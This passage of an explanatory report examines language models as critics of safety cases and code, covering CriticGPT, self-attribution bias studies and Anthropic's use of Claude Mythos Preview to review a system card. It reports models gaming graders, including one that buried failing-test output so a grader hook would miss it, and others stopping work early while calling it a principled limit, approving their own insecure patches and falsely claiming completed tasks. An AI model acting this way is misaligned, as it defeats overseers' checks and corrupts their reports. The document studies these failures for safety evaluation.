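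For the drone, the model also suggested five plausible defeaters that the researchers had not recorded, including birds that attack the drone and force it to keep dodging. All five are in-flight hazards, not flaws in the reasoning. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) cites a warning by Mallory Graydon of NASA that such searches redefine defeaters as hazards and may not replace a proper safety analysis. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) examined whether science supported the enthusiasm for using models in this field. According to Yu and colleagues, it concluded that more research was needed to tell.

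It is also hard to say what counts as a good defeater. Rohlinger and colleagues used 171 defeaters that a model had generated for *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* from two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the accelerator. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw is, where it lies and why it matters. For the cruise control, they gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each score, chance alone would produce 57%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, is therefore slightly negative:

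κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

Chance agreement is high because both experts gave most of the reasons full marks, but they still disagreed on 33 of the 75. They agreed better on where the flaw lies, with a kappa of 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores, using defeaters on which the experts had agreed. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. The program could help sort a long list of defeaters, but a full score means only that a defeater is specific and reasonable, so someone still has to check whether it is true.

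### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by planting the faults themselves. OpenAI did this with code in 2024 when it trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on contractors' ratings of those answers, so if a contractor missed a bug, the training could reward ChatGPT for writing it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's Python code and describe each one as if they had just caught it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew the bug, they could easily see which critiques had found it.

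CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience, typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code. But they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely outperform the model.

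Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made. The 63% figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI had trained CriticGPT mostly on planted bugs. However, ChatGPT's own bugs were easier, since a person had already caught each of them.

CriticGPT also invented problems. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The function checked only whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also accept a file in "/safedir-old". CriticGPT caught this security flaw, but it then objected that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for it to write to them.

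Its designers could choose how many such complaints to tolerate. They generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones and more trivial complaints.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors working with CriticGPT received its critique already filled in and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mainly improved precision. Their filtering was imperfect, and they sometimes made mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

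In another experiment, an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors judge harder code. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and they could not run either.

### Critics with more access

OpenAI's later reviewers can examine more than the code they are asked to review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use. When they gave GPT-5 only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could also search the whole codebase and run the code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. For an assurance case, the equivalent would be access to the test reports and logs behind each solution, which the models in Yu and colleagues' experiment did not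 have.

At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate only approximates the reviewer's precision, because an author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct comment. The rate is 46% for code changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people. Codex and its reviewer use the same underlying model, so a bias towards its own work could also affect these results.

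Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each finding to be worth the trouble of reading, which they express as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

As with the invented references, a finding is less likely to be correct when faults are rare. Suppose an assurance case has 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, and a critic flags 80% of the unsupported claims but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

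| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40/135, or about 30%, because sound claims outnumber unsupported ones by 19 to 1. If r is recall, f is the share of sound claims that the critic wrongly flags, and b is the share of all claims that are unsupported, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

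Perfect recall would raise precision only to 34%. Cutting the false flags from 10% to 2% of sound claims would raise it to 68%.

Precision also depends on the share of the document's claims that are unsupported. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same critic would make 160 real findings and 80 false ones, a precision of 67%. A critic can therefore look much better in a test on documents full of planted faults than it would on a carefully written case. When McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless", people confirmed a serious problem in only 24% of the answers it criticised.

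The ten missed claims are among the 865 that the critic did not flag, about 1 in 87 of them. Someone who checks only the critic's findings will not see them, so Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

### Making the critic quote its evidence

If a critic reports only that "claim 412 is unsupported", a person has to find the claim, read everything cited for it and work out what the finding means. At 20 minutes each, checking all 135 findings would take 45 hours.

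A better instruction is to have the critic quote the evidence for each finding. For a contradiction, it quotes both passages. A missing record can't be quoted, so the critic instead quotes the claim and everything cited in support of it, names the record the claim needs, and lists where it looked. A program can then check that the quotations are genuine and that the critic hasn't left out any of the cited evidence. Gemini's finding about underinfusion would fail this check, because the diagram lists evidence under that goal.

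Suppose this check rejects 45 of the false findings and 4 of the real ones by mistake, and a person needs only 5 minutes for each remaining finding. These numbers are assumptions, and a company would have to measure its own.

| | Findings without quotations | Findings with quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings | 40 | 36 |
| False findings | 95 | 50 |
| Precision | 30% | 42% |
| Unsupported claims missed | 10 | 14 |
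| Time to check each finding | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total checking time | 45 hours | About 7 hours |

Most of the saving comes from the shorter checks. Even if the program rejected nothing, the work would take about 11 hours.

An objection can quote a real passage and still be wrong. CriticGPT attached its comments to quoted lines of code, and the line that opened the file for reading did exist. So the critic should also give its reason and state the conditions under which the doubt applies. *Defeater Cards* argues that nobody can properly evaluate or rebut a challenge without a reason.

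The four lost findings matter too, because they would probably include doubts about unstated assumptions. The analysts who questioned the 10 MHz signal had no contradictory passage to quote. A critic could put such doubts in a short, separate list of questions for an engineer who knows the system.

The more harm a missed fault could do, the more time a reviewer should spend on weak findings. In the example without quotations, the reviewer spends 45 hours to find 40 real faults, or just over an hour for each. A developer might reasonably refuse to spend that long on small bugs. But an unsupported claim about a drug pump could do enough harm to justify far more than an hour of review, so a reviewer of safety cases should accept more false alarms than OpenAI does for everyday code.

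## Experiments on models judging their own work

The easiest way to get a second opinion on an agent's work is to ask the same agent. For example, after the agent writes code, a developer asks it "is this safe to merge?", and it answers with its earlier reasoning still in its context. Accountants would call this a self-review threat, and researchers have measured how much harm it does.

A model may approve its own faulty work because it is lenient toward that work or because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the fault. The hook that returned status 1, and so blocked nothing, could pass review for either reason. A lenient agent could spot the mistake in someone else's hook but still approve its own. An agent that believes status 1 blocks a command will approve the hook whoever wrote it, and so will other copies of the same model. Hiding the author's name might remove the leniency, but it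 cannot correct the false belief about status 1.

### The same patch in two parts of a conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested for leniency by moving a piece of work around within a conversation. A chat with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's own. The researchers compared three formats:

- **Fresh context:** the user opens a new conversation by presenting the work and asks for a rating.
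- **Previous turn:** the work sits in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates work as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the work is its own. The work being rated is identical, so differences in quality or style cannot explain the gap. The researchers also varied who had actually produced the work, so they could tell whether the conversation format alone caused the gap.

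The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. (The paper gives the total as ten but names eleven.) In the main coding test, the models wrote patches, or small code changes, for real software problems from a collection called SWE-bench, and the collection's own tests showed which patches worked. In a second coding test, the researchers planted comments in the code that appeared to come from its maintainers and asked for insecure changes. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked the model how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. Other tests involved agents that use a computer or an email account and might, for example, forward confidential documents to an outsider.

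Every model showed the bias, though not on every task. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. The most extreme reversals came from the email test, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

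The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good code from bad among the patches that could be tested. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where it rated each patch in the reply that contained it. It therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a fresh context and about 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

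GPT-5's ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so raising the pass mark to correct for this bias would reject more good patches along with the bad ones. If all the ratings had risen equally, a higher pass mark could have corrected for the bias.

The experiments used short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues do not know how the bias behaves in the long sessions typical of real coding agents. Their results for essays, which the judges had not written, are also hard to interpret. According to the text, models more often went easier on essays presented as their own, but in the table, seven of the ten models were harsher on them. Either the text or the table may have the sign reversed.

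### Saying who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also tried telling the model who had written an insecure patch. In a fresh context, they said that the model itself had written it, said that another model had, or did not mention an author. The average ratings in these cases usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Putting the patch in the model's own earlier turn had a much larger effect.

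That larger effect mostly disappeared in the coding tests when a different model had written the patch. The researchers conclude that the judge recognises its own answer, though they have not established how. In the computer-use test, however, the ratings still shifted even though the actions came from prepared scenarios and none were the judge's own work.

This matters to anyone who tests a critic before relying on it. A company might collect faulty hooks written by its engineers, insert them into an agent's earlier turns and measure how many the agent catches. When Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches in the self-attributing formats, it scored 0.99, the same as GPT-5 in a fresh context. A company seeing this result would expect the critic to do equally well on code the critic wrote itself, and might set its pass mark on that basis.

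### A label on identical work

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect from labels. The study used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and a task in which the models write no prose. Each of ten models chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

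The researchers wanted to test for self-preference, the tendency of a model to score its own output above other models' output. Earlier studies had struggled to distinguish self-preference from quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Having the models select sentences from a shared list removed differences in writing style. Their selections still followed a pattern, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

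Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that can be written as

score = overall average + β × (1 if the judge made the selection, otherwise 0) + judge's severity + selector's quality + effect of the individual selection.

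β is the extra credit that judges give their own selections once severity and quality are accounted for. It was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every selection one of two neighbouring scores.

Because dropping judges can skew the result, the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let the degree of favouritism vary by judge. They again found no significant self-preference on average, but the judges differed considerably. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased, because some may favour their own work while others mark it down.

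In a second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model", so half the labels were false. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label. The true source of the selection had no significant effect. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

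The researchers repeated the labelling test with research proposals, which are closer to the kind of document a safety critic reads. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A safety review is more like judging whether a plan will work than judging whether a story is original, so the 0.43 figure is probably a poor guide to it. Chae and colleagues say it is unclear whether labels have a similar effect on tasks with checkable answers.

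### Anthropic's tests of Claude as a grader

Anthropic has a practical reason to study this bias, because it uses Claude models to grade the behaviour of other Claude models and has had Claude review its assessment of Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which the model scores recorded agent sessions from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour. In some sessions the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic tells the grader that either Claude or another leading model produced the session, then compares the scores. It runs four versions, varying whether it tells the grader that the grader is Claude and whether the grader can reason before scoring.

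Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any version of the test. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, favoured sessions attributed to Claude by up to 0.4 points. In the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a bias of less than 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when reminded that it was Claude, and Sonnet 4.6 showed it in three of the four versions of the test. Anthropic also tested a pre-final version of Mythos Preview and found a bias of less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Opus 4.7 seems to have shown more favouritism than the older Opus 4.6, so newer models are not always less biased.

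This test can show only whether a grader responds to a label. A small model from Claude's Haiku class, different from all the graders, produced every session. Anthropic chose this design so that graders couldn't recognise their own work. Opus 4.8 could therefore show no bias here and still be lenient about code it had just written.

The Opus 4.8 card also reports how Opus 4.7 graded several Claude models on following Claude's constitution, the document that sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values. Opus 4.8 came first or statistically tied for first on all 15 measures. Anthropic cites the label test as a reason to think that bias explains little of this result, although the grader was the model that had shown a small bias. A general preference for Claude wouldn't explain why one Claude model beat the others. Anthropic's other caveat is more serious, because a model that reasons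 like its grader may score well for that reason alone.

### How far the results conflict

The main results differ in what the researchers changed and in who had really produced the work:

| What the researchers changed | Material | Real author | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the conversation | Insecure patches | The judge | Approval five times as likely in one setting |
| Stated author | Insecure patches | The judge | Usually within 0.5 points on a ten-point scale |
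| Stated author | Story elements | The judge or another model | 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Stated author | Agent sessions | A small Claude model | Up to 0.4 points out of 10 for Opus 4.7, none measurable for Opus 4.8 |

Khullar and colleagues treat the effect of a stated author as negligible, while Chae and colleagues present it as an important source of bias. Yet the three effects of labels are similar in size, at about 5%, 7% and 4% of the available range. Two of the studies tested the same model, Opus 4.7. In the story experiment, it gave work labelled as its own 0.3 points more than work labelled as another model's, or 5% of the range. Anthropic's highest figure for the model was 4%.

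So a label alone seems to move scores by a few per cent, and perhaps not at all for the newest of these models. Only Khullar and colleagues asked models about work they had just produced in the same conversation. The smaller results don't contradict the large effect they found in that setting.

### Faults that two reviewers both miss

A model that cannot see why its answer is wrong will prefer it to the right one, which looks like favouritism even if the model cannot tell who wrote either answer. Chae and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roytburg and colleagues, which attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions. If that is right, much of what researchers have called favouritism is closer to a failure to recognise errors.

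Blind spots matter most when a company adds a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer misses a share p of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they coincide exactly. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each misses 20% and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. For 100 faults, of which the first reviewer misses 20, the results are:

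| Correlation | Of those 20, the second reviewer finds | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |

A second reviewer with different blind spots from the first can therefore be more useful than a stronger one with the same blind spots. If the first reviewer misses 20% of faults, an independent second reviewer who misses 40% would leave 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% undetected. A second reviewer who misses only 20%, but whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the first's, would leave 12%, the same as an independent reviewer who misses 60%.

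The correlation ρ is harder to determine for real models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured models from six labs on nine tests of behaviour and ability. On the ability test, the average results of the other models predicted which subjects a given model would be weak in, with a correlation of 0.83. Only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to the individual model. A critic from another developer will therefore tend to be weak in the same subjects as the model whose work it reviews, though not necessarily on the same questions, so 0.83 is not a value for ρ. Models differed far more when they acted as agents that had to follow a company's policies, where up to 97% of the variation was specific to the model. This suggests that one model's record is a poor guide to another's on such tasks.

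In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models compare pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, and checked the verdicts against people's preferences. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people 68.8% of the time. A majority vote of the top five judges agreed 68.2% of the time, and a vote of all twelve agreed 63.7% of the time.

The top five judges were right about 64% of the time on average. If each had the same chance of being right on every comparison and their errors were independent, a majority vote would have been right about 74% of the time. Voting did worse than this, which suggests that the judges tended to be wrong about the same comparisons. Some of the overlap may come from the human annotators, because when an annotator made an unusual choice, all the judges that disagreed would count as wrong.

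An agent and its reviewer can run on the same model without sharing a serious blind spot. In the coding test by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 in a fresh context rated nearly all of its failing patches below its working ones. It could evidently detect most of the faults it had made, at least on those tasks.

### Attempts at self-correction

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tsui and colleagues in which models corrected errors that came from an outside source but not identical errors in their own output. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot fully explain why the models failed to correct their own errors.

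More reasoning does not reliably remove models' bias towards their own work, even though newer reasoning models have a chance to notice mistakes as they work through a problem at length before answering. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason when it assessed the risk of its patches, and found no consistent change.

Recent models seem to be more open about faults they notice. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude analyses data that include a few broken measurements, using a program it wrote or was given by Anthropic. The program might count each broken measurement as zero, which distorts the average. Earlier models often noticed the problem and reported the figure anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first model that never reported a false figure in this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of a later model, reports that they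 falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than previous models did.

Anthropic describes the data test as a simple "toy" evaluation that is less informative about long sessions. The Opus 4.8 card also gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. According to Anthropic's labels, the model ignored a correction in three of them and also skipped an easy check in two of those three. The examples show that outside feedback is not enough if the agent can disregard it. Because Anthropic picked them as illustrations, they don't show how often such failures happen.

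A model's description of its own habits can't replace checking its work. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the replies with what the models did. The correlation averaged 0.04, which is close to zero. Models also estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. An auditor should therefore give almost no weight to an agent's statement that it would never edit its own hook.

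### Which remedies work

The best-tested remedy for leniency is to have the model judge its work in a fresh context. This restored GPT-5's ability to tell its good patches from its bad ones without switching models. Khullar and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer a follow-up question because it is simpler to build and reuses computation from the conversation. Those advantages don't seem to justify the leniency when the answer decides whether a risky action goes ahead.

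Hiding the author's name from the critic is also easy, and Chae and colleagues found no average self-preference when they did so. The critic should get no authorship label, because telling it that another model wrote the work also distorts the score. GPT-5.5 scored work about a third of a point lower when it had that label. Omitting the label won't help if the work still appears in the critic's own earlier turn. Chae and colleagues say that further research must establish whether withholding authorship works reliably.

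Using a critic from a different model family only partly addresses leniency and blind spots. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a judge and a related model that had written some of the answers. In nine of them, the judge favoured the related model's answers, so a newer or larger model from the same family as the model under review is not a neutral critic. The results for majority votes also suggest that adding more models does not guarantee better judgement. A company can test a proposed second critic by planting faults and counting how many it finds among those the first critic missed.

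Blandfort and Pawar found a modest advantage for an outside model. Given the record of another model's past behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's behaviour in new situations with a correlation of 0.28. When the models predicted their own behaviour from the same records, the correlation was 0.19. Models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. Most of the useful information was in the record, so a critic needs access to measured behaviour more than it needs the author model's insight into itself.

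Of these remedies, only outside evidence, such as a test run, can reveal a fault that no available model would recognise by reading. Khullar and colleagues used test results to score the judges' ratings but did not show them to the judges, so their experiment does not show whether seeing a failed test would have overcome the bias. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that a code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms once it could search the codebase and run the code, but they made both changes together, so the contribution of running the code is unclear. The critic also has to choose the test independently. In the case of the faulty hook, its author had supplied two passing tests, and both made the same mistake about exit statuses as the hook.

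## Claude's review of Anthropic's alignment assessment

A company can combine several of these remedies by giving a draft to a model that did not write it, along with internal records to check it against. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. It had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, review the alignment assessment in the system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The assessment is some 70 pages on whether Opus 4.8 deceives users, cooperates with misuse, hides its abilities or undermines safeguards. People at Anthropic are responsible for the text, but Claude models ran and scored many of the tests it describes.

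### What Mythos Preview had to work with

In section 6.1.3 of the card, Anthropic reports that it gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft and access to many of its internal Slack channels, including the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment. Mythos Preview could also direct subagents, AI agents that each take on part of a job. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with the internal discussion and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns and other important shortcomings, but not for typos.

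Few critics get this kind of access. Anyone can check the card's summary against its tables, but a reviewer would need to read the internal messages to notice, for example, that staff had argued for a week about a problem the draft mentions in half a sentence.

The prompt also asked for a short opinion that Anthropic could publish. It told the critic not to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims that Anthropic could not confidently stand behind. Those are reasonable limits for a public document, but they mean readers may not see everything the critic found. For the next system card, published twelve days later, Mythos Preview reviewed a draft about a different model and also gave Anthropic a list of candidate concerns. Anthropic thought the review was slightly warmer in tone than the list seemed to merit, but published the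 review without the list.

### What the critic asked Anthropic to change

Mythos Preview judged the draft broadly accurate and candid. It found no false statements and no evidence that anyone had left things out in bad faith. It asked for three changes, concerning a missing check, a near-inconsistency, and a claim that may have lacked support.

The missing check concerns graders, the programs or models that score a model's attempts at tasks during much of its training. The training reinforces whatever scores well. Anthropic found that in about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 worked out what a grader would reward instead of what the task was meant to achieve. For example, a user asked an early version to schedule something for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about this, the model reasoned that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, although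 nobody had mentioned a grader.

Anthropic concluded that this trend had not led to more unwanted behaviour. Mythos Preview objected that no evaluation specifically tests for training-gaming, in which a model works out what its training rewards and does that, whether or not its developers intended it. This objection is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it questions whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested would also score well on ordinary behavioural tests, so good scores cannot rule out training-gaming.

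The card describes Opus 4.8 acting on such reasoning. In one session, a hook had a language model grader read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and send the agent back to work if it found evidence of failing tests. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the hook and decided that the grader was wrong to reject its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large volume of passing output to push the earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes that the grader read. Anthropic calls such cases very rare, and one case doesn't contradict a claim about overall rates. But a test for training-gaming would measure this kind of behaviour.

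The critic's request about early stopping is harder to classify, but inconsistency is the closest of the three faults. Pilot users had complained that Opus 4.8 stopped work too soon. Mythos Preview reported that the model presented this as a principled limitation, and that evidence from its internal activity suggested it was aware of taking a shortcut. Mythos Preview asked Anthropic to connect the section on pilot feedback more explicitly with the section on the model's internals. The two sections need not contradict each other, but someone who read only the first might conclude that the model is too cautious, and someone who read only the second might conclude that it knowingly cuts corners.

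The possibly unsupported claim is in section 6.3.7, which discusses the speculation about graders. Mythos Preview recommended confirming that a statement there about late training was based on a check of the released version of the model across the relevant types of task. If staff had read transcripts from a slightly earlier version, or from only one type of task, the evidence would be real but would not support a claim about the released model.

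Another part of the card shows why the type of task matters. In a biology test, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards prioritized the part of the task it expected to be easiest for a grader to check. This doesn't refute section 6.3.7, because customers never got that version. But someone who read only transcripts of office software, where Anthropic had found most of its clearest examples, would have missed this behavior.

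### Anthropic's reply and the published text

Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. It did not respond to the other two points individually or say whether it had changed the draft. The draft is not public, so outsiders can only check whether the same gaps remain in the published card.

The assessment's summary of findings and section 6.3.7 both state that speculation about graders did not lead to more unwanted behaviour, and neither mentions the missing evaluation. The section on pilot feedback lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" without referring to the evidence from the model's internals. Section 6.3.7 states that staff saw no clear instances of similar overt reasoning in the final model, but it does not give the number of transcripts or the types of task. Anthropic may have made changes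 that readers cannot see. Publishing the review was still useful because it tells readers about a limitation that the summary leaves out.

The next card, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, covers two of these subjects in more detail. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 reasoned about graders during training, then altered the model's internal activity to reduce this reasoning. This changed some of the model's habits, such as emphasising how well it was following instructions, but Anthropic saw no significant effect on more serious alignment traits. Anthropic also found cases where Mythos 5 stopped a task early and internally attributed this to fatigue or a limited token budget without telling the user. Anthropic does not credit the earlier review for this work, which had probably already begun, since the two cards are only twelve days apart.

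### A review that copied the previous one

Mythos Preview had already reviewed the same section of the card for Opus 4.7, the previous model. When Anthropic first asked it to review the Opus 4.8 draft, it found information about that earlier review and produced "a very similar review rather than working from scratch". This resembles what psychologists call anchoring, where people's judgements stay too close to an answer they have already seen.

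A copied review can miss new problems. According to allthings.how's summary of the Opus 4.7 review, Mythos Preview noted that Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure, that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases, and that questions remained about evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). A critic that started from this list would probably find some of the same problems in the next card, since many releases are rushed, but it would be less likely to notice new ones, such as the increase in speculation about graders. Readers might also take the second review as independent confirmation of the first.

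In an added note, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview not to read or anchor on discussion of earlier reviews, and named places where it might come across "spoilers". The published review raises different points from the one for Opus 4.7, so the note seems to have helped. But a model can ignore an instruction, and it could use a list of places to avoid to find the old reviews. It would be safer to remove that discussion from the material the critic can search, or at least to check its search history afterwards. Any company that stores a critic's old reports among its working files could have the same problem.

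### What the comparison could not reveal

Comparing a draft with internal discussion shows whether Anthropic reported what its staff believed, but not whether those beliefs were correct. Anthropic does not report that Mythos Preview reran any tests. If staff had misread a result and repeated the mistake on Slack, the draft would match the discussion and the comparison would not reveal it. Mythos Preview may have taken its point about training-gaming from staff messages.

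The critic also cannot find a problem that nobody in the company has noticed. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing the recent disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. If staff did not know about those incidents when they drafted the earlier cards, the critic could not have found them by searching Slack.

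The critic, Mythos Preview, also reviewed only the alignment section. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the executive summary described the alignment risk as low, while a later section described it as very low. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Both passages are outside the alignment section.

Mythos Preview also helped produce the assessment it was reviewing. Anthropic's automated audit tested Opus 4.8 in 2,600 simulated sessions, and Mythos Preview was one of the two models that played the investigator. It also graded 780 transcripts for signs that Opus 4.8 was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. The draft therefore rested partly on Mythos Preview's judgements, which is a self-review threat under the accountants' code. Anthropic also wrote the prompt, granted the access and decided what to publish, so the review has little independence of incentives.

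### Evaluators from one model family

Other Claude models had similar roles throughout the assessment. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. A version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safeguards was the audit's other investigator, and Opus 4.7 also graded how well Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution. Because these models may share blind spots, their agreement that Opus 4.8 behaves well is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated critics. Anthropic's self-preference test varies only the label on the work, so it does not rule out shared blind spots.

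This is an objection about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Evaluation awareness gives another reason to doubt that these tests do. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to compare transcripts, the model very consistently rated those from real internal use as more realistic than those from most of the tests. It could in principle behave differently in the two settings, so good results might come from a well-behaved model or from one that recognises a test. Anthropic responds that changing the model's internal activity to make it less aware of evaluations had only moderate effects on its behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but moderate effects still matter when the claim is about rare and serious misconduct. The experiment also assumes that the change did reduce the model's awareness.

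Reading a model's written reasoning has a similar weakness, because a model can stop writing down its speculation about graders and still act on it. Section 6.3.7 is reassuring in that overt speculation of this kind seemed to have disappeared by the end of training. However, Anthropic's analysis of Opus 4.8's internals suggested that a small share of training episodes contained similar reasoning that the model never wrote out. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 almost never puts this reasoning into words.

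The best answer to the objection about one model family is that Anthropic also relied on people and outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the company Andon Labs ran their own tests of Opus 4.8, and experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts. Reviewing the draft is also easier than grading behaviour. To notice that a concern from Slack is missing, the critic mainly has to compare two sets of text, so it matters less whether the critic shares Opus 4.8's idea of good behaviour. A model from another developer might have different blind spots, but Anthropic would have to let it read confidential messages.

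This answer is only partly convincing. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and the critic still has to decide which omissions are important. If Claude models tend to treat some kind of behaviour as harmless, Mythos Preview could see staff discussing it, notice that the draft leaves it out, and still not report the omission.

### Reviews of earlier and later cards

Anthropic has published similar reviews for at least three other cards:

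| Card | Critic | Shortcomings mentioned | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
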